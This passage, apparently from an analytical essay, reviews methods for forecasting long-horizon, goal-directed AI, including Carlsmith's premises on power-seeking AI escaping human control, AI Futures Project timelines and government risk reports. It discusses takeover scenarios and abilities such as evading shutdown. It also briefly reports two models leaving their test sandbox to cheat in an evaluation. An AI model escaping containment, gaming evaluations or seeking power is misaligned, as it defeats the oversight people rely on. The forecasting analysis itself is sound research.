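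None of these rules is right for every purpose. The mean is correct if exactly one of the three experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric rule has a different advantage. When new evidence changes everyone's odds by the same factor, it gives the same result whether the answers are revised before or after pooling. If the evidence doubles everyone's odds, for example, both orders give 17.2%. With the mean, pooling the revised answers gives 28.9%, but revising the original mean of 20.3% gives 33.8%.

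Saeri and colleagues had a practical reason to use means. Each expert's five probabilities add up to 100%, and so do the five means, but medians and geometric pools generally do not. But a mean can hide disagreement. A mean of 17% for misalignment could come from a panel in which everybody says 17%, or from one in which a third of the experts say 45% and the rest say 3%. The median of the divided panel would be 3%, and the geometric rule would give 8.4%. Since the experts diverged sharply, the choice of rule probably matters a lot here.

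The confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty, because, like the band around ESPAI's curve, they show only how precisely the team knows the average. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, would be just as narrow if all the experts shared the same bias.

### Cooke's classical model

All three pooling rules above weight every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers choose about ten or more quantities in the experts' field whose true values the experts do not know. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

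Her three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let $p_i$ be these expected shares and $s_i$ the actual shares over *N* questions. The mismatch between them is

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The organisers calculate it by comparing $2N \times I(s,p)$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard test for mismatches of this kind.

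Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions. The counts of true values in Ana's four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so two fall outside her 90% ranges, and she scores about 0.83. Ben's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six fall outside his ranges, and he scores about 0.002.

An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds a second score that rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organisers can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, Ben would have no influence on the final forecast, regardless of his reputation.

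Test questions about AI would be easy to find. Organisers could ask about the time horizon of the next model METR tests, or the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents will complete next spring, and wait a few months for the answers. LEAP's organisers already collect 25%, 50% and 75% values for many quantities. These values divide each forecast into four bins of 25% each, so the organisers could calculate weights for the experts once enough questions had resolved. Saeri and colleagues asked no test questions, so nobody can weight their experts in this way.

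It is much less clear that the weights would improve a forecast of long-horizon AI. A person who knows METR's methods well should be good at predicting its next measurement, but that knowledge may not help her judge whether, by 2035, an AI will pursue a goal for months. The weights also might not settle the main disagreements. The experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about equally accurate on the early questions, so performance weights would have given little reason to prefer one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

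### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to the basic Delphi design. Researchers have used it mostly in ecology and biosecurity. The experts first investigate a question on their own and give a private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss the evidence with a facilitator, who encourages them to explain unusual answers and clear up ambiguous words. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically without requiring the group to agree.

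Under the protocol, experts estimate a quantity such as a date by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the extremes first should stop people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side. Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level before comparing them.

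Suppose an expert says that an AI will first complete a three-month project between 2029 and 2050, with a best guess of 2035 and 60% confidence in the range. To turn this into an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side by 80/60:

$$2035 - 6 \times \tfrac{80}{60} = 2027, \qquad 2035 + 15 \times \tfrac{80}{60} = 2055$$

This rule can give absurd results for events that may happen soon. An expert who says 2028 to 2045, with a best guess of 2032 and 40% confidence, would get an 80% range that starts in 2024, although no AI had done this by then. The method also needs a latest plausible date, which someone who thinks the event may never happen cannot give. A two-part question like LEAP's on AGI would avoid this problem.

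Discussion would probably have helped the Delphi panel with its trouble defining goals. A facilitator could have asked whether the coding agent that deletes a database counts, and had the group agree on one definition before anyone gave a second estimate. But discussion somewhat reduces anonymity, since people who talk to each other can recognise a senior colleague and defer to her. IDEA also works best with small groups, so an organiser with 272 experts would have to run many sessions in parallel.

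Nobody seems to have published a forecast of long-horizon, goal-directed AI that uses either Cooke's model or the full IDEA protocol. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed a sequence close to IDEA's, and most of its participants hardly changed their views. IDEA would probably be more useful for a narrow question, such as when an AI will first run a three-month software project alone, where much of the disagreement may be about what counts as "alone".

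## Estimates built from separate premises or models

A Delphi panellist who gives misaligned AI a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe has made one estimate that covers whether such AI is possible, whether anyone will build it, and whether people can stop it. With decomposition, experts make each judgement separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers into a probability or a date.

For a probability, the rule is to multiply, with each factor assuming that everything before it is true:

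$$P(A_1, \ldots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1})$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that by 2035 an AI could complete a three-month software migration alone, and a 50% chance that firms would let it if it could. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that both will happen. If she learns that insurers refuse to cover such projects, she needs to revise only the 50% estimate and multiply again. To estimate a date, a forecaster can extend a measured trend until it reaches a level she judges high enough.

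### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to break a forecast about goal-directed AI into separate premises is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the probability that by 2070 AI systems will seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

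His premises are about APS systems, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An AI that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify if it isn't choosing its output to achieve an objective. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in pursuit of an objective, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans.

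Carlsmith does not require an APS system's objectives to be long-term. A system can qualify even if it plans only while carrying out a task and has no objectives between tasks. His estimates are therefore about goal-directed AI, but not specifically AI that plans over months.

| By 2070, assuming all the rows above | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
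| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

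Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six. The result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not give new figures for the paper's premises. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, the product of the six probabilities would only have risen to 9.9%. So he must have raised his probabilities for some of the later premises, or given more weight to catastrophes outside the six.

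### Feasibility by 2070

The feasibility and incentives premises matter most for whether goal-directed AI will appear. Multiplying their probabilities (0.65 × 0.80) gives a 52% chance that APS systems will be affordable and that there will be strong reasons to build them. This is close to, but not the same as, the chance that somebody builds one.

Carlsmith spends very little time on feasibility. He cites a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI systems with the human brain, extended trends in machine learning, and put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. He also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where, in April 2021, the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. He puts little weight on the figures from the first AI Impacts survey because the answers were so inconsistent.

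His 65% is therefore a personal summary of other people's forecasts, some of them for quite different targets. This seriously limits the use of his work for predicting timing, since he breaks down almost everything else but not that. He says a probability below 10% would seem "weirdly confident" to him. That is reasonable, since an APS system does not have to match people at everything.

### Incentives to build

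Carlsmith discusses incentives in much more detail, arguing mainly that agentic planning is useful. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning an election involves choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. An AI that could not do this would be of limited help with these tasks. To be a good strategist, it would also need to understand who holds power over what.

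Developers might also build APS systems without wanting planning for its own sake. Training one general agent and adapting it to many jobs could be cheaper than building a separate system for each. Planning could also emerge unexpectedly in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. Carlsmith counts both possibilities as incentives. In his analogy, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, demand for tables creates an incentive to make flammable ones, even if buyers would be happy with fireproof ones.

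Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that the incentives to build AI that plans will be weak, mostly because he is unsure whether planning is necessary. He thinks people have a poor record of arguing that an AI will need some ability for a task because humans do. Self-driving cars, for example, manage without much understanding of the broader situation around them. Companies might also prefer specialised systems, which may need less planning, or avoid planners because they are dangerous.

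Another possibility is to divide the work among several systems. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive's planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their earnings, another that judges whether they are legal and ethical, and another that splits them into tasks. The whole arrangement tries to maximise earnings even though no single system does. Dividing the work therefore does not necessarily avoid goal-directed AI, though it would let people check the plan between steps. Carlsmith expects companies to be tempted to remove those people as they become the slowest part of the process.

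Events since 2021 support the incentives premise. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Customers are evidently willing to pay for software that plans and acts on its own for a while. This revenue does not show that they want software with strategic awareness or plans lasting months, but few people who doubted the demand for agents in 2021 would have predicted it.

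### Where reviewers and superforecasters disagree

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review a draft, and published twelve of the reviews, some added later. Several reviewers gave their own probabilities for the six premises. Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment to ask superforecasters, some of them experts in AI, about the premises. The superforecasters first answered alone and wrote reviews, then challenged one another's reasoning on a shared platform, where others joined in. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's most recent forecasts.

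The table compares these medians with the answers of Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, and of another reviewer whose total was similar to his.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Another reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 15% | 40% |
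| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 50% |
| **Feasible, with strong incentives** | 52% | 72% | 24% | 20% |
| **Product of all six** | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible and that people would have strong incentives to build them, and they thought alignment would be harder. Their figures for these three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But their figures for the next three, which cover damage, loss of power and catastrophe, multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The biggest gap is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow until humanity lost control for good, which he gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%.

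A low estimate of catastrophe is therefore not evidence that a forecaster doubts goal-directed AI will appear. The superforecasters may have expected people to shut down or contain the systems after the first expensive failures. Their 40% for the last premise is also partly a moral judgement, since it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be. Their record of accurate forecasts about elections and oil prices doesn't give them special authority on that moral question.

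Garfinkel reached a similarly low total for different reasons. He was much less confident than Carlsmith about feasibility and the difficulty of alignment, and those two differences alone make his total about six times lower. He thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, and he wanted a clearer account of what planning contributes to the argument. The other reviewer shared Carlsmith's view of alignment but thought that AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, and that the result might not be so bad.

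The estimate for incentives is 80% or 90% in all four columns. If this small group is typical, people who have thought about the argument in detail disagree much more about when APS systems will be feasible than about whether anyone would want them.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters for the chance of AGI by 2070. Their median was 40%, half their figure for APS systems. A single person with those beliefs would see at least a 40% chance that APS systems will be feasible by then but AGI will not exist. The definitions may not differ enough to justify such a gap, but these forecasters thought that goal-directed AI could be possible without AGI.

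The group also had some trouble with definitions. One AI expert saw two ways to read "strategic awareness" and gave a set of probabilities for each.

Someone with similar beliefs can reach a similar overall probability without being influenced by Carlsmith's numbers. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided he had been too sceptical about large-scale failures and moved to about 4%. He thought the difference from Carlsmith's 5% was tiny compared with the uncertainty in all these figures, and the superforecasters' answers suggest he was right.

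### Whether multiplying steps makes the answer too low

Critics say such estimates often commit the "multiple stage fallacy". If a forecaster divides an event into many steps and gives each a cautious-sounding probability, the product will be small for almost any event. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a six-step event at most a 53% chance. Dividing the same event into twelve steps lowers that maximum to 28%.

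People may also fail to take the word "assuming" seriously. Suppose a hidden fact, such as whether present training methods will keep working, is equally likely to be true or false. Three premises each have a 90% chance if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Without further information, each premise has a 50% chance, and a careless forecaster would multiply these to get 12.5%. But learning that the first premise holds makes the hidden fact more likely, and so makes the other two more likely as well:

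$$0.50 \times 0.82 \times 0.89 \approx 0.365$$

The careless answer is about a third of the correct one. Carlsmith's premises probably depend on each other in this way. For example, a large failure is far more likely if alignment turns out to be much harder than building attractive but dangerous systems. He tried to allow for this, but nobody can be sure of having done it fully.

Carlsmith accepts that the bias is possible but argues that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook the many things that some events require. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of things going well and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

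These checks are weaker than they look. Carlsmith deliberately made his figures consistent across the versions, and he admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The positive version has the same steps in the same order, with each probability subtracted from 100%, so it was bound to give the same answer.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agrees with the conclusion of Carlsmith's report and calls the report well reasoned. But he objects to presenting catastrophe as a chain in which every link must hold, when there may be many separate ways to reach it. A real reversal of the argument would ask what has to go right. If a good outcome needs four independent things, such as workable alignment methods and cautious companies, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all four is 41% and the chance of failure is 59%.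 Multiplying probabilities tends to lower the estimate for whichever outcome is placed at the end of the chain, and the choice of outcome can matter more than any single premise.

The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the premises. This gap does not necessarily show the bias, because it could arise even if every forecaster was consistent. As with LEAP's two-part question about AGI, the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

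The objection applies much less to the 52% estimate for feasibility and incentives, which multiplies only two probabilities. A forecaster who thinks both premises depend on the same hidden facts could raise the estimate somewhat, but not tenfold.

### Whether the choice of premises makes the answer too high

Decomposition can also make a conclusion seem more likely than it is. The person who writes the premises chooses the scenario and asks everyone else to comment on its steps. By the time readers reach the premise about disempowerment, they have spent many pages imagining power-seeking AI systems and companies that deploy them anyway. Such detail can make an event easier to picture and so easier to believe, as naming a cause probably did in the AI Impacts survey.

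Carlsmith has a version of this worry. The argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future usually prove wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses it with already share his concern. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities but was not very confident that he had succeeded.

One reply is that people who disagree can put their own numbers into the argument. Garfinkel and the superforecasters could do this and get totals more than ten times lower. Another reply is that the product is too low because it covers only catastrophes that meet all six conditions. For instance, Carlsmith points out that someone might build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives.

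Both replies have some force, but a reviewer who changes the numbers still accepts the structure. Garfinkel was sceptical of the notion of an AI's "objectives", but he could express this in the table only by lowering a probability that is supposed to mean something else. It would be better to have several people write decompositions independently, including people who think the conclusion is false, and compare the results. Until someone does this, the individual answers are more useful than their product. They show, for example, that Carlsmith and the superforecasters would gain little by arguing about timelines.

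### Turning time horizons into a date

Two of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later worked on the problem that Carlsmith had mostly left to others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where Lifland, a superforecaster, joined him. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In December 2025 it published the AI Futures Model, which combines measurements of AI progress with its creators' judgement.

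The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI that met this standard would have to handle long projects without help from human engineers. It would not need to be good at anything else or to have goals beyond the work the company gave it, so the milestone is evidence about long-horizon planning in one field.

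In August, the AI Futures Project explained a method for estimating a date that begins with METR's time horizons. Forecasters judge how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then use that to estimate how much "effective compute" it would take. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a company can increase it by buying chips or improving its algorithms.

A stripped-down calculation shows which assumptions matter most. If the horizon is now *H*, the required horizon is *R* and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the number of months left is

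$$T = d \times \log_2\frac{R}{H}$$

In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, steady doubling gives these dates:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three working years | Late 2031 | Spring 2030 |
| One working year | Early 2031 | Autumn 2029 |

The required horizon is the least certain input, but it has a small effect on the estimated date. Cutting it from three years to one brings the date forward by six to nine months, and with four-month doublings a tenfold error would shift the date by 13 months. The doubling time matters more. At METR's original seven-month pace, the one-year requirement would be met in 2032.

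### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on 2 April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Input | Where it comes from | Change in April |
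| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons of AI models | METR's measurements | Newer set of tasks, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Current doubling time | The authors' reading of those measurements | From 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) |
| 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs | Judgement | Kokotajlo's estimate fell from three years to one |

The AI Futures Project also considered evidence from outside its model. Anthropic's annualised revenue had continued to grow about tenfold a year, and events were moving at roughly 65% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. Some researchers at AI companies expected automated research even sooner, but the project gave their opinions little weight.

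Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. METR's measurement of the same model also supported the faster doubling time, so the model brought his date forward twice. This might be justified, because someone who uses a model every day learns things that METR's tasks do not capture. But a single strong release can easily have too much influence when it affects both the measured trend and the forecaster's impression of how much progress is still needed.

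Kokotajlo's date is also more than a year earlier than steady doubling implies. To get from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to a working year by mid-2028, the horizon would have to double about every two and a half months. He presumably expects progress to accelerate, for instance because AI will increasingly speed up AI research. He may be right, but the mid-2028 date depends heavily on a speed-up that METR's trend cannot yet confirm.

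Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and data, but their medians are two years apart. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader said his date for automated coding was closer to Kokotajlo's, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He added that his views were not very stable on reflection. A forecast with so many adjustable inputs can look more precise than the opinions behind it.

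Kokotajlo's forecast differs much more from that of the LEAP panel, whose median expert expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2030. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder two years earlier, and thinks it needs a horizon about 250 times as long. At most one of these forecasts can be roughly right, and METR's measurements should show which within a couple of years, if METR can still find long enough tasks.

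In August the AI Futures Project added ways to forecast coding automation from revenue and from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers' work. It reported that its dates had become slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Using several methods is sensible because flaws in METR's tasks do not affect revenue figures. But each method still requires a judgement about what level would indicate that coding had been automated. Nobody knows, for example, how much revenue would show that engineers were no longer needed. The methods are also not independent, because one very good coding model will raise time horizons, uplift and revenue together.

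None of these inputs represents a decision to hold AI back, so the dates are best read as forecasts for a world without a deliberate slowdown. The forecasters would like there to be one. In August the AI Futures Project published proposals for regulating the pace of AI development in the United States, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. If governments or companies did slow down, the arrival of an Automated Coder in 2035 would not show that Kokotajlo's forecast had been wrong.

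## Horizon-scanning reports and the effect of their time window

The AI Futures Project tried to forecast when a single milestone would be reached. Governments usually need advice on many risks at once, so they often commission horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The resulting reports seldom include a date or probability for long-horizon, goal-directed AI. Their writers choose in advance how many years to cover, and a report that covers only the years to 2030 can make such AI seem remote even if its writers expect it in 2035.

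### From scope to review

Whoever commissions a report first sets its scope and its time window, the period it covers. In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the British government released several reports on AI. One covered only generative AI, and only up to 2025. It drew partly on intelligence assessments and warned that generative AI would make attackers more capable, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Another, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), covered the most capable general-purpose models up to 2030.

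The writers then gather signals from published research and experts. The Government Office for Science did this between April and September 2023, with help from more than 50 experts. The signals of goal-directed AI were weak. AutoGPT, a program that let a language model work towards a goal set by its user, often got stuck in a loop, and claims that it had built an app were hard to verify. Language models could sketch a plan's main steps but were worse at producing a plan that someone could carry out. They also planned less well when researchers gave the key variables in a problem random names, which suggested they were partly matching patterns in their training data.

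Signals like these show which way a technology is moving, but not how fast. The office concluded that agents would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction before they could do more than basic tasks without human oversight, but it did not estimate when they would have these improvements. It considered numerical forecasts limited because they can leave out regulation, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems. It also shared the usual doubts about definitions and sampling in expert surveys.

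When the writers summarise the evidence, they have to express both likelihood, which is the chance that something will happen, and confidence, which is how good the evidence for that chance is. Readers easily confuse the two. For example, a forecaster can give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads with high confidence, and give long-horizon AI a 50% chance by 2040 with very little confidence.

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale for likelihood:

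| Phrase | Approximate chance |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The Government Office for Science's paper uses several of these phrases. For example, it says frontier models are "almost certain" to become more capable over the next few years, provided their developers can still get data, computing power, money and skilled staff.

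Finally, outsiders review the draft. The office thanked staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many academics, and noted that the paper did not necessarily reflect their individual views. It was wary of some of this expertise because many people who say that AGI is close have a commercial interest in it. The reviewers disagreed about whether AGI was possible at all, so the office probably had to settle for wording that few of them would object to. The longer version of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, acknowledges that experts developed and reviewed them quickly for the summit and may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

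### Five scenarios for 2030

More than 30 experts from industry and academia, and many government departments, contributed to the office's scenarios. They worked with five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

The office combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a method for handling several uncertainties together. Analysts list a few possible outcomes for each uncertainty, then discard every combination that contains a contradictory pair. Three outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 3⁵, or 243, possible futures. If AI hardly improves, for example, it cannot also replace most office workers, and ruling out that pair removes 27 futures. From those that remain, the analysts choose a handful of very different futures and write a story about each.

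| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Pursuit of goals over many steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers have combined AI systems into autonomous agents | Agents devise strategies with sub-goals, and sometimes hijack data and computing power to complete a task |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow but capable systems automate work in some sectors | Systems need less human oversight than before, but each works in a limited field |
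| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, with widespread crime and misuse | Plays no important part |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A large company claims to have built AGI, and the evidence seems to support it | The system plans complex tasks and sets its own sub-goals with little or no oversight |
| AI disappoints | Systems are only slightly better than in 2023 | Systems struggle with tasks of several steps and usually need close supervision |

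The office stresses that its scenarios are not predictions, so the central role of goal-directed AI in two of the five does not mean that the office gave it a 40% chance by 2030. It chose the five to be different from each other. A set with four disappointing futures and one dramatic one would have been less useful for planning, even if disappointment was far more likely. The office also left out new government interventions and any largely benign future, because it wanted officials to test their own policies against difficult conditions. As a result, the set is more pessimistic than a summary of what experts expect would be.

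The scenarios are more useful for finding out when a policy would fail. For example, the office mentions requiring companies to report when they train very large models. This might work in the "knife edge" scenario, where a large company needs enormous computing power to build its system. It would help much less in the "unpredictable" scenario, where volunteers combine smaller systems that need less data and computing power. Even without knowing which scenario is more likely, readers can see that a government relying only on this rule would be unprepared for the second.

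In both scenarios with goal-directed AI, the important breakthrough comes near the end of the window, in the late 2020s or as 2030 approaches. Neither scenario says how long the agents' tasks can be. The office defines agency as the ability to perform several steps in a row, without help, to try to complete a high-level task or goal. This definition would cover both an agent that books a flight and one that runs a software migration for three months.

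### What the office concluded about loss of control

The office describes three ways AI could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence, and only the first depends on goal-directed AI. In the first, a highly agentic system pursues the goal people gave it in a way that harms them, and avoids being corrected or switched off. In the second, a single company's model comes to control many essential systems, which then fail. In the third, people gradually hand over critical systems to AI that they do not fully understand and can no longer do without. The last two could happen with AI that never plans beyond its current task.

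The experts broadly agreed that the most dangerous abilities would include agency, evading shutdown, cooperating with other capable AI systems, self-improvement, and telling training apart from real use. They disagreed about when any of these would appear and whether they could emerge without anyone designing them. The second disagreement matters for policy because a government ban on deliberately building a dangerous ability is less help against one that emerges unexpectedly.

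The consulted experts' estimates for AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office does not report how many people gave each answer, so readers cannot work out a median or tell whether the early dates came from one expert or many.

The paper concludes that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that many experts saw it as "highly unlikely". The first phrase is a statement about confidence and is compatible with almost any probability above zero. The second is about likelihood and would mean about 10–20% on the intelligence scale, which is higher than the 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment in the main AI Impacts survey. The experts probably meant something much smaller, since the body of the paper describes their view as "very low likelihood", with few plausible routes to such an outcome. A minister who read only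 the summary could misjudge the probability by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit also asked for a regular review of the scientific evidence. The latest is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full control of the content.

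The experts' task was to synthesise existing evidence. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) that they make no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes the findings easier for countries with different policies to accept, and it leaves each government to decide how much preparation an uncertain risk deserves.

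According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an article on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report describes how AI systems might escape everyone's control if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to Computer Weekly, the report found that AI systems could not yet cause such a scenario, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might. The contributors were more definite that agents already make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

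"Too little evidence" describes a level of confidence. It should not reassure anyone, because it would be equally true if loss of control were two years away and nobody had good evidence of it. "Vary widely" is less informative than the surveys, which show how the experts' opinions were spread.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July tested the February assessment that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), two OpenAI models left their isolated test environment, without being told to, so that they could cheat in an evaluation. This is evidence that AI can evade at least some controls, but not that it can plan over long periods or resist shutdown, so the assessment could still have been right. But a reader who took "not yet" to mean that none of these three abilities would appear soon would have been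 wrong within six months.

### Ways of dealing with the distant future

Bengio and his colleagues had to discuss loss of control because it was part of their subject. Reports with a narrower scope or an earlier end date can cover it in a paragraph or leave it out.

Horizon-scanning reports can exclude long-horizon, goal-directed AI by scope, without judging whether it is plausible. A report on generative AI to 2025 need not discuss a system that somebody expects in 2035. A report can also limit the type of AI it covers. The main discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), covers systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and leaves out powerful narrow ones such as AlphaGo. An AI that could plan a computer intrusion over several months but do little else might fall outside that limit. When a report leaves out long-horizon AI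 because of its scope, the omission is not evidence about how likely such AI is.

Other writers judge the danger too distant to matter yet. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a new assessment every five years. It covered everyday life in a typical North American city up to 2030, according to Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030*. Stone and colleagues found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. A summary with nearly the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016), repeats their explanation that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future.

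This is one of the few explicit expert judgements about long-horizon, goal-directed AI from before 2020, but it is hard to interpret. The panel did not say whether "near future" meant five years or the whole period to 2030. "Self-sustaining" is also a demanding condition, and an AI working for months on a goal set by its manager might not meet it.

The physicist Max Tegmark thought the panel had been too quick to dismiss risks from unexpected advances, according to an article republished by gotcha!. He objected in particular to its claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible, which some AI researchers considered too pessimistic. Stuart Russell also asked whether the panel's outlook was too rosy, but he agreed that AI was not an imminent threat. This is consistent with his argument about badly specified objectives, which does not depend on a particular date.

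The Obama administration published a similar judgement in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016). The White House held five public workshops and received 161 written responses to a request for information. The report's opening letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

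The word "consensus" overstates the agreement among experts shown in the council's own report. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now. The report also cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. If "very unlikely" means a 10% chance by 2036, someone who accepted both that figure and 50% by 2040 would have to think the probability rises by 40 percentage points in four years. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but it did not explain why it preferred later dates.

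It then argued that the dates hardly mattered for policy, because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term risks. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, a critic replied that people would one day be able to buy intelligence, and that those who could not afford it would have no part in important decisions. This objection concerns how the council judged the consequences, and a reader could accept it together with the council's dates.

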